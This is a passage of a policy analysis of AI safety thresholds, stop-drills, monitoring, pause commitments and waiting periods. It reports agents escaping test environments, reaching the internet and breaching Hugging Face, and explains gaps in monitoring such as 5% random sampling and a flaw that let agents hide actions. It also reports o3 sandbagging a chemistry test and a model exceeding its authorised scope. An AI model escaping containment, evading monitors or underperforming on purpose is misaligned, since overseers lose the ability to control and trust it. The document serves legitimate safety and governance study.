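The response time, L, depends on what people are trying to stop. A company may take weeks to analyse a worrying test result and halt a research programme. If an agent has escaped from its test environment, people have hours or minutes to stop it before it does something irreversible. The growth of the model's capability hardly matters over such a short period.

LUMINA-30's calibration note for the Pre-Critical Recursive Cutoff proposes measuring this with a stop-drill, a controlled exercise that tests whether staff can still intervene in time. The organisers record how long each step takes. They also record whether staff could isolate the system or roll it back to an earlier state, and whether the logs were complete. Here is an invented result:

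| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Detect the problem | 15 |
| Judge how serious it is | 10 |
| Authorise a stop | 45 |
| Issue the stop command | 5 |
| Get the command to every machine | 20 |
| Confirm that everything has stopped | 25 |
| Total | 120 |

If the agent needs 90 minutes to copy itself to an outside server, the company has failed the drill. No single step looks unreasonable, but an agent that acts every five seconds takes 1,440 actions in two hours. Letting the engineer on duty order a stop without asking a manager might cut authorisation to five minutes and the total to 80 minutes. That change requires no spending on equipment, though it would probably cause more unnecessary stops.

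The last two steps are easy to neglect. If the command reaches 99 of 100 machines, the copy on the last machine may be able to restart the others. Rollback needs its own measurement because stopping an agent doesn't invalidate the passwords it has stolen, and someone has to find and cancel each one.

Under the note, a company whose times exceed the "expected escalation window" should treat its ability to intervene as degraded. The note gives no method for estimating that window, but tests of how quickly a model can complete an attack would be a reasonable starting point.

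Drills probably make a company look faster than it is, since staff often know about them in advance and nothing is working against them. Unannounced drills at night would be more realistic. The slowest result also matters more in an emergency than the average, which can hide it. If nine drills take one hour each and the tenth takes 13, the average is 2.2 hours.

### OpenAI's detection figures

Response times from real incidents are rare. Some of the best come from OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October. In September, a model in training exploited an error in the settings of DNS, the internet's address system, and reached the live internet from an environment meant to be isolated. According to Business Today, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. In a stop-drill, those 18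 minutes would cover detection and the start of judging how serious the breach is. The decision, the stop command and the confirmation would take additional time.

On 28 July, while AISI was testing OpenAI models, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. OpenAI reports that AISI stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detection. Adding that hour for the later steps to OpenAI's 15 minutes suggests that a well-prepared organisation might contain a breach about 75 minutes after it begins. This estimate is rough because the two numbers come from different organisations and different kinds of breach.

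OpenAI also replayed its records of the July attack on Hugging Face through the new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company's view that its staff would have had time to interrupt the agents well before they reached outside services.

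Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out that these figures come from the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent validation. A replay is also easier than a live test. OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident, so it already knew what this attack looked like, and recorded agents can't notice the monitors and change their behaviour. The September result is therefore better evidence, although it is a single case.

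Above all, a replay doesn't test whether anyone would act on the alert. A security tool warned OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but those on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents use the board and reach the internet. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone quote the company's admission that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Faster detection would have done little to change the June decision, since the people who made it already had the warning.

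OpenAI was much slower still to recognise its agents' part in the attack. According to the Reuters reporting in Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, the agents first tried to break out around 9 July, and OpenAI connected them to the intrusion only after Hugging Face described it publicly on 16 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained several inaccuracies but didn't identify them. If the dates are right, the delay was about a week. Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of their work on Hugging Face's systems within 13 hours, so even a response on the next working day might have come too late.

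Detection times apply only where monitoring is running. OpenAI had mainly monitored internal use of frontier models and their main training runs, not every run in which a model could use tools. Diario TI notes that the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the evaluations where the July incident began. The company now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. A company that publishes a detection time should also publish the share of its agents' activity that the figure covers.

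How often monitors check an agent also limits how quickly they can respond. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that, for the most sensitive work, an AI reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. If a turn lasts ten hours, the check may come long after any damage. OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart.

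For other work, small classifiers called activation probes first scan the model's internal activity. OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass as harmless. If the probes can't recognise a new kind of misbehaviour, the random sample has a 5% chance of including the first case, a 64% chance of including at least one of the first 20, and a 95% chance only after about 59 cases. Sampling is a good way to discover a recurring fault, but it offers little protection if the first case is a disaster.

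### False alarms and misses

NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI designed the probes to catch as many risks as possible, even if that means some false alarms. That makes sense for a first check, because a false alarm uses only a little computing power. Halting a training run is far more expensive, so setting the threshold for a halt means balancing the risk of stopping safe systems against that of missing dangerous ones.

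Suppose 2% of new models are dangerous, missing one costs £200 billion on average, and stopping a safe one costs £1 billion in lost time. The error rates below are also invented.

| Threshold | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models missed | Expected cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 5% | 40% | £1.65 billion |
| 23 hours | 20% | 10% | £0.60 billion |
| 10 hours | 60% | 2% | £0.67 billion |

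For the 23-hour threshold, the calculation in billions is

(0.98 × 0.20 × 1) + (0.02 × 0.10 × 200) = 0.196 + 0.4 ≈ 0.60

This threshold is the cheapest of the three, but not by much. If a miss costs more than £245 billion, the 10-hour threshold becomes the better choice, although it stops most of the safe models. For a loss of control that people could never reverse, the cost of a miss has no obvious upper limit, and the calculation would favour stopping almost everything. In such cases the calculation isn't enough to choose a threshold, because the result depends mainly on the cost someone assigns to a miss.

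Using stages makes this trade-off easier. If crossing the threshold triggers only a £10 million review, and the review recognises every dangerous model it examines, the expected cost at 10 hours falls to about £86 million per model, compared with £402 million at 23 hours. Cheaper actions can therefore have lower thresholds than expensive ones.

When false alarms are frequent, people also stop believing them. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 runs, of which one is dangerous, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would produce about 100 false alarms for each real one, so staff who dismissed every alert would be right 99% of the time. OpenAI's later layers address this by having an investigating agent read more of the record before the system alerts anyone. If the agent cleared 95% of the false alarms, about five would remain for each real one, and staff could reasonably investigate every alert.

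### Deriving a threshold from a tolerated risk

The danger level in the margin formula has to come from somewhere. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose starting from the amount of harm that society is prepared to tolerate. They distinguish a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do, from a risk threshold, which states how likely and how severe a harm may be. Their method derives capability thresholds from risk thresholds in three steps:

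1. Decide on the tolerated risk.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the paths from a model's abilities and other factors to the harm.
3. Find the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the tolerated level.

For example, suppose a regulator tolerates a chance of 1 in 10,000 per year that an AI agent causes a week-long regional blackout. A very simple risk model might be

annual risk = (chance that an agent attacks the grid) × (chance that nobody stops it) × (chance that the attack succeeds)

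If experts put the first term at 1% per year and the second at 10%, the third can be at most 10%. Testers would then look for the capability level at which models succeed in 10% of attempts against a simulated grid. They would treat that as the danger level and use the margin formula to calculate the threshold from it.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate such risks well enough. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this, citing the lack of past incidents, the difficulty of estimating rare catastrophes and poor understanding of why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about potential attackers and society's weak points. In the blackout example, if each of the two expert estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the permitted success rate could be from about 1% to 90%. A company could also exploit this uncertainty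 by choosing estimates that suit it.

In reply, Koessler and colleagues say that risk estimates should inform decisions without determining them. Companies would use the estimates to help set capability thresholds, alongside expert judgement and safe design principles such as redundancy. They would then base most decisions on capability tests, which are much less uncertain. To discourage companies from producing convenient estimates, regulators could check them, or companies could ask different people to assess each step of a risk model. Koessler and colleagues also point out that companies already implicitly accept some risk whenever they release a model.

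This reply is partly persuasive, but it shifts the uncertainty to the choice of threshold. Testers might measure a 10% success rate quite precisely and still be guessing that 10% is the right threshold. The advantage is that other people can see the guess and improve it. They also have more evidence than in 2024, since the incidents and simulations of 2026 provide some early data on how often agents attempt unauthorised attacks and how often someone stops them.

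Other industries are an uncertain guide to how much risk to tolerate. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, regulators accept an annual probability of anywhere from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Dutch nuclear regulators accept a probability of one in 100,000 per year for accidents that kill ten people but only one in a billion for those that kill 1,000, so a hundred times as many deaths requires a probability 10,000 times lower. A similar rule would suit AI, where the worst outcomes are also the hardest to reverse.

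Separate risk limits can add up to more total risk than intended. American regulators once allowed a rocket launch a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers, such as explosive debris, and later replaced these limits with a total of 100 in a million. If a staged cutoff allowed the whole tolerated risk separately for self-improvement, external actuation and infrastructure dependence, the total could be three times as high as intended. If five developers each used their full allowance, it could be 15 times as high.

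### Berkeley's recommendations

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, argues for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety while evidence is scarce. It recommends acting once a model increases a risk substantially, without waiting for the increase to become severe.

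Raman and colleagues recommend running a larger test when a result's confidence interval overlaps the threshold. Suppose the threshold for some ability is a score of 50, and a model scores 40 on average with an interval of 25 to 55. The average is below the threshold, but the upper end of the interval is above it, so the model doesn't yet pass. Four times as many trials would roughly halve the interval, to between about 32 and 48 if the average stayed the same, and the model would then pass. This gives developers a reason to run more precise tests, since an imprecise result counts against them.

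Raman and colleagues want larger safety margins for models with published weights, because a developer can't withdraw them. For such models, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the one Anthropic had set, which was expert human ability in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They would also set some thresholds without counting on safeguards, since users can often get around these or remove them with further training. They treat self-replication as a possible red line but would put the threshold several levels earlier, perhaps at the point where a model can obtain computing power and pass identity checks but can't yet complete the whole process.

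Thresholds should not be so low that any detectable improvement counts as intolerable, because developers would then have a reason to avoid sensitive tests. A small increase should instead prompt a closer look and more work on safeguards. How early a threshold should trip can also depend on the available defences. Software companies can often repair a security flaw quickly, but physical protection against a biological attack takes much longer, so the biological threshold should trip earlier.

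These recommendations are too vague. Raman and colleagues define "substantial" as greater than detectable, which leaves a wide range, and their examples of more precise thresholds contain placeholders such as "x%" instead of numbers. They also say that evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model, which would be difficult with this wording.

One of Raman and colleagues' thresholds for model autonomy applies when a model substantially accelerates research and development in AI or another sensitive field. Anthropic has probably crossed it, given METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up driven mostly by AI. Raman and colleagues don't think every threshold should lead to an immediate halt, and some may call only for stronger risk management. This threshold now makes sense as an early stage that requires closer review and tighter security, with a higher, numerical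 threshold for halting development.

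## What happens when a threshold is crossed

When a system crosses a threshold, someone must act, and the possible actions range from running more tests to switching the system off. OpenAI and Anthropic took several of these actions in 2026, but rarely because a measurement had reached a level they had set in advance.

### Seven possible restrictions

The table lists the main actions from least to most restrictive.

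| Action | What it prevents | What it costs | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | A decision based on one doubtful result | Days or weeks of staff and computing time | A result clearly below the threshold |
| Limits on tools | Harm through a particular channel, such as payments or the internet | Any work that needs the channel | Safeguards that work on that channel |
| Restricted release | Misuse by strangers | Revenue, and useful access for honest customers | Filters that reliably block dangerous requests |
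| Bar on AI research | A new model speeding up work on its successors before people understand it | Part of the developer's lead | The end of a fixed period and a satisfactory review |
| Pause in training | A more capable model, and accidents during training | Idle chips and lost time | Evidence that the training environment and the model's behaviour are safe |
| Isolation | Contact with outside systems, including copying itself to them | Every service the system provides to outsiders | Repaired containment, with all stolen passwords cancelled |
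| Shutdown | Any further action by copies the operator controls | Everything that depends on the system | A new case for its safety, which may never come |

The order is only approximate, because these actions prevent different things. Restricted release limits outside access to a model, but the developer's own staff and agents still use it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were running in an internal test. A pause in training delays a more capable model but doesn't affect existing ones. Isolation does little to slow self-improvement, since a laboratory can automate its research on computers with no outside connection.

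The action has to fit the indicator. If self-improvement is too fast, barring AI research or pausing training would help. If a system can reach too much of the outside world, isolating it or limiting its tools makes more sense. If people depend too much on a system, a working fallback has to come first.

Even the milder actions can take substantial computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. When the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the staff who let the evaluation continue in June would probably have had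 to stop it.

A developer that restricts a model's release can lose much of its lead. Anthropic held back its Mythos models from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Some people may also have bypassed the restriction. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview on the first day.

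### The restrictions of 2026

Six cases are public enough to compare.

| Date | Action | Trigger | Duration | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training and delayed its largest planned run | The attack on Hugging Face, and early signs that GPT-6 Astra was Critical for cyberattacks | Two weeks; the large run waited until 28 August | Stronger containment, wider monitoring and more evidence of aligned behaviour |
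| August | Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments | Apparently the discovery that its models had breached three organisations | Several weeks | Anthropic's own judgement |
| 1 September | OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities | OpenAI designated the model Critical | No end date | OpenAI's own judgement, as it widens access |
| 20 September | OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days | Repairs after simulated escapes |
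| 28 September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Open-ended | None announced |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay in pretraining its next model | No incident; a decision to meet a higher standard | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its security and alignment |

The designation of GPT-6 Astra is the only case in which a threshold in a company's policy clearly led to a restriction. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached that level. It allowed only the Astra work that met its strictest security requirements, so many training and evaluation jobs waited until staff moved them to better-protected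 systems.

OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model was Critical, and began releasing it two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI plans to loosen the restrictions through an access programme called Daybreak.

Only 27 days passed between the preliminary finding and the release of a model at the framework's highest level. The release was consistent with the policy if the safeguards were adequate, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

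OpenAI paused some training in August both because the attack on Hugging Face had exposed faults in its containment and because the finding about Astra meant that the next escape could be worse. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then examined the affected jobs one at a time before letting them resume. The August pause lasted two weeks and applied to reinforcement learning for models intended for release. Meanwhile, OpenAI used smaller training runs to gather evidence of how its models behaved before starting the largest run.

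Anthropic responded similarly to its own incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company disclosed the three breaches on 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

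GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout because of safety concerns its researchers raised. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that internal tests had found that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. The decision therefore followed a measurement, but OpenAI seems to have published no limit on how often a model may exceed its authority. The tests also concerned propensity, which none of the three main indicators measures, so a cutoff based only on those indicators might have let this model through. OpenAI continued to develop more capable models after shelving this one, and AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December.

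Anthropic's pretraining delay was voluntary. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company wanted time to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff to this work and plans to move more than 100 others. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

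Critics doubt that the delay was much of a sacrifice. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, as a risk for investors. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Tech Trenches still accepts that some delay happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

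Incidents contributed to three of the six restrictions, counting OpenAI's mixed case in August. Only one restriction clearly resulted from a fixed threshold, and it limited who could use the model's most dangerous abilities but did not keep the model off the market. No restriction resulted from a threshold for self-improvement or dependence. So far, developers have mostly stopped work after something has gone wrong, so they are relying on lagging indicators.

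Six cases are too few to establish how well thresholds work, and the public is more likely to hear about a break-in than about an unannounced decision to hold a model back. Engineers had something specific to repair after the incidents, which may explain why those pauses were short. A dangerous capability has no equivalent repair, and the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra was a tendency of the model itself.

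### How OpenAI's September pause ended

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company says the pause lasted 11 days, so it would have started on 20 September, the day the model reached the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the breach to 2 September, which doesn't fit an 11-day pause and is probably a mistake. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

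Before resuming frontier training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents left their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI fixed the faults, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred internet access during frontier training.

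One fault was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Its developers had corrected the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a version with the correction. OpenAI's containment had therefore depended partly on software that other people maintained.

The exercise is good evidence that the pause was useful, since the agents found real escape routes and OpenAI closed them, but it is weaker evidence that training is now safe. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There may still be routes that take more effort, or routes where the monitors would notice an agent only after it was out. A more capable model may also find weaknesses that the agents in the exercise missed.

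Outsiders hadn't confirmed the repairs either. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but they said they had not verified this. The public evidence for ending the pause therefore came almost entirely from OpenAI.

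### Why pause commitments weaken

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for this change is that if a careful company stops while its rivals carry on, the less careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses revenue and influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic can do more to raise industry standards when it is ahead, because competitors copy practices that attract staff and customers to the leading company. He accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

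However, the exception covers most of the situations in which a pause would matter. Amodei writes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a four-month lead could pause for three months and stay ahead, but with a one-month lead it would drop to second place, and the policy would no longer require it to stop. The commitment would therefore lapse in close races, when it is most needed because developers are under the most pressure to cut corners.

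OpenAI's clause on competitors' releases, described earlier, has a similar effect. OpenAI says it would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed before using it. The case for the clause is strongest for misuse. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to attack hospitals, OpenAI prevents less harm by blocking the same requests. The case is much weaker for loss of control, because each poorly controlled system adds another chance of disaster. If two such systems each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. A clause that treated these dangers separately would be easier to defend.

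Defenders of the early commitments also say that companies always meant to revise them. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compares them to the first version of a software product. Companies would publish vague and incomplete rules, notice the problems and improve them, because research thorough enough to justify detailed rules could easily take decades. He suggests that critics should focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions.

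This argument justifies some revisions, but not all. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an earlier example from May 2025. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safety requirements before it reached the third. It then applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 without having published everything it had promised for the fourth. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete answered that the original promise had included detailed tests for warning signs, and that a commitment means little if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny.

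Developers could revise their rules and still make promises that others can rely on. A company might announce each change with its reasons and apply any weaker rule only to models whose training began at least six months later. It could then correct mistakes, but it couldn't relax a rule to release a model that was almost ready. Competitive pressure would remain, so some developers now want the law to apply the same limits to everyone.

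### A waiting period for new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. In a November essay, he turned this argument into five principles for American legislation. Three concern risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and he would let the government block the commercial release, training or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. The other two principles would limit the pace of development.

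Under the first limit, a developer that finishes a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei intends the wait to stop development from reaching what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

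Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that period, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security work is exempt. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

In Burtsev's model, a waiting period lengthens the delay before an improvement speeds up further research. If the recursive reproduction number is 2 and the delay is six months, a small lead can grow at most fourfold in a year. A 90-day waiting period lowers that maximum to about 2.5-fold, but a 14-day period lowers it only to about 3.6-fold. The current reproduction number is probably well below 2, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict its effect.

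Lifland (2026) gives a more detailed forecast in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. In his group's model, waits of 60 to 90 days delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If developers kept to a 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland says the uncertainty is large.

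By the same model's estimate, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay has little effect because research continues during it, so the training run starts later but with better methods. A waiting period, by contrast, prevents the newest model from being used in research. The length of a restriction therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much it slows development.

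Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day period hopelessly inadequate. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that six more generations of Claude separate the take-off of self-improvement from a decisive level of capability, which gives a total wait of 84 days. The true delay would probably be shorter, since people and older models would keep working during each wait. Lifland argues that two weeks may still be useful as a rehearsal, because a company can find out what breaks when it withdraws its best model from research.

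A law would have to close several loopholes:

- The wait applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A developer could split one large advance into five small ones and never trigger it. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the best one that has already completed a wait.
- The period starts when training ends, so a developer might use an unfinished version to improve its successor. The rule should cover unfinished versions too.
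- Safety research is exempt, but much of it also helps capabilities. A better way to detect cheating, for example, can make training more effective. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself.

The waiting period is easier to apply than most of the thresholds discussed so far because nobody has to prove that a model is safe before the wait ends. This is also its main weakness, because the new model goes into use after 60 days even if people have learned nothing in that time, or have learned something alarming and the agency hasn't extended the wait.

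Amodei's final principle addresses this weakness. If a model reached a set level of capability, its developer couldn't continue training or deploy it until safeguards had improved to match. This is a staged cutoff with a condition for passing each stage, similar to the perplexity-based limits that OpenAI's leaders have proposed. Amodei doesn't offer a finished set of levels.

Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that developers can use for AI research. Because risk assessment is so immature, he expects unavoidable disputes over whether a particular model is safe enough. Officials could measure computing power more directly than safety, although a cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. A cap could also be combined with thresholds, slowing progress while researchers develop tests good enough to decide when a model may pass the next one.

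### Arguments over mandatory limits

Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers have signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages in support. The letter asks for the ability to slow down, and people can support that without agreeing on when to use it.

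Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a stricter bill that would impose a ban, whereas Amodei's waiting period would only slow development. A ban avoids many arguments about which safeguards are good enough, but it needs a definition of the forbidden system that officials can apply before anyone has built it. An American ban would also leave developers in other countries free to continue.

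*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty with commentary, is meant to address that problem. Countries would postpone superintelligence until it could be developed safely, phase in the restrictions, and locate AI chips in order to monitor them. Lifland lists this among the agreements he would accept. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate with China, then resume slowly if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

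Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology and believes people can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how he would discover that he was wrong. The objection is fair, because a promise to stop if Anthropic changes its mind doesn't set a threshold for stopping.

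Other critics think even moderate rules would protect the companies already in the lead. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this criticism in June, when Amodei first asked for mandatory testing. After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, said the rules would let incumbents "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase. He also asked who would control the officials with the power to shut systems down. Amodei answers that a well-defined administrative process would prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland sees many problems with the power to block models but still thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

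Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small firms would be exempt. But a new competitor would face the full cost of assessments and tests just as it began to catch up. The waiting period would delay companies but require little legal work. The definition of which models trigger it would largely determine whether the law protected the leader or held it back. If only models that advanced the industry's frontier triggered it, the leader would wait most often, and companies behind it would gain. Every company would have to wait if the trigger were surpassing its own best model.

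Critics have also accused Anthropic of wanting its rivals to wait while it catches up. That doesn't fit well with the charge that it is protecting a lead, but lawmakers can take from both that a developer has a stake in the rules it proposes. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa as doubting that Anthropic's earlier call, in June, for a coordinated slowdown was genuine. He thought Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead".

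The objection about China is stronger, because the proposed law would bind only American developers. Amodei estimates that American models are usually six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the waiting period delayed the most capable systems by three and a half to five months, as Lifland's forecast suggests, it would use up more than half of a six-month lead but less than half of a 12-month one. The lead may also be smaller than Amodei thinks. Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with published weights, scored only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. But one index is weak evidence, and people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic say that both companies have much more capable unreleased models.

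Amodei would combine the American rules with tighter controls on chip exports, so that Chinese developers couldn't easily use the delay to catch up. thezvi agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But export controls make cooperation harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the September proposals as an attempt to restrain China's AI and preserve American dominance.

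The White House has rejected a slowdown. Trump responded to the September essay with "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, said that if Amodei truly believed AI could end humanity, he had no business running Anthropic. The administration has instead relied on a voluntary accord, signed on 29 September, in which leading developers agreed to police themselves. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Amodei's proposals go further, with mandatory tests and limits on recursive self-improvement. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a developer that broke it by continuing past a dangerous result would face no legal penalty under it.

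## Verifying that a threshold has or has not been crossed

When a developer announces that its newest model is below the threshold for halting development, the model may still be more capable than the test showed, or the developer may have tested the wrong version or left out an unfavorable result. Better tests would reveal hidden ability, but they wouldn't prevent misreporting. Even an accurate, honestly reported result won't convince a foreign government that can't see the evidence.

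### Hidden ability

Testers can fail to bring out what a model can do, usually because they give it poor tools, too little time or unhelpful instructions. This is called under-elicitation, and repeating the test with the same setup doesn't fix it. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). After 100 straight failures, that upper limit falls to about 3%, but it applies only to the model with those tools and instructions. In one of the coding experiments described earlier, a better scaffold alone roughly tripled a model's score.

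Safeguards can hide ability too. A filter that blocks hacking requests lowers a model's score on a hacking test without making the model less skilled. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company therefore gives cyber evaluators versions of its models with reduced safeguards.

A model sandbags when it deliberately scores below its ability. OpenAI and Apollo Research found examples in a 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. In one scenario, OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test after reading that developers would not deploy models that did too well at chemistry. Its written reasoning showed that it decided to get some answers wrong on purpose. The researchers designed the scenario to see whether this could happen, so the result is only weak evidence of how often models sandbag in ordinary tests.

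In the study's main experiment, the researchers tried to train this behaviour away by teaching o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to consult a written set of rules against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

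Those results are less encouraging than they would otherwise be because the models often recognised the tests. In one training run, the rate at which a model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also raised and lowered this awareness, and found that models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks its actions are real.

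If a is the share of test cases in which a model knows it is being tested, then

measured rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

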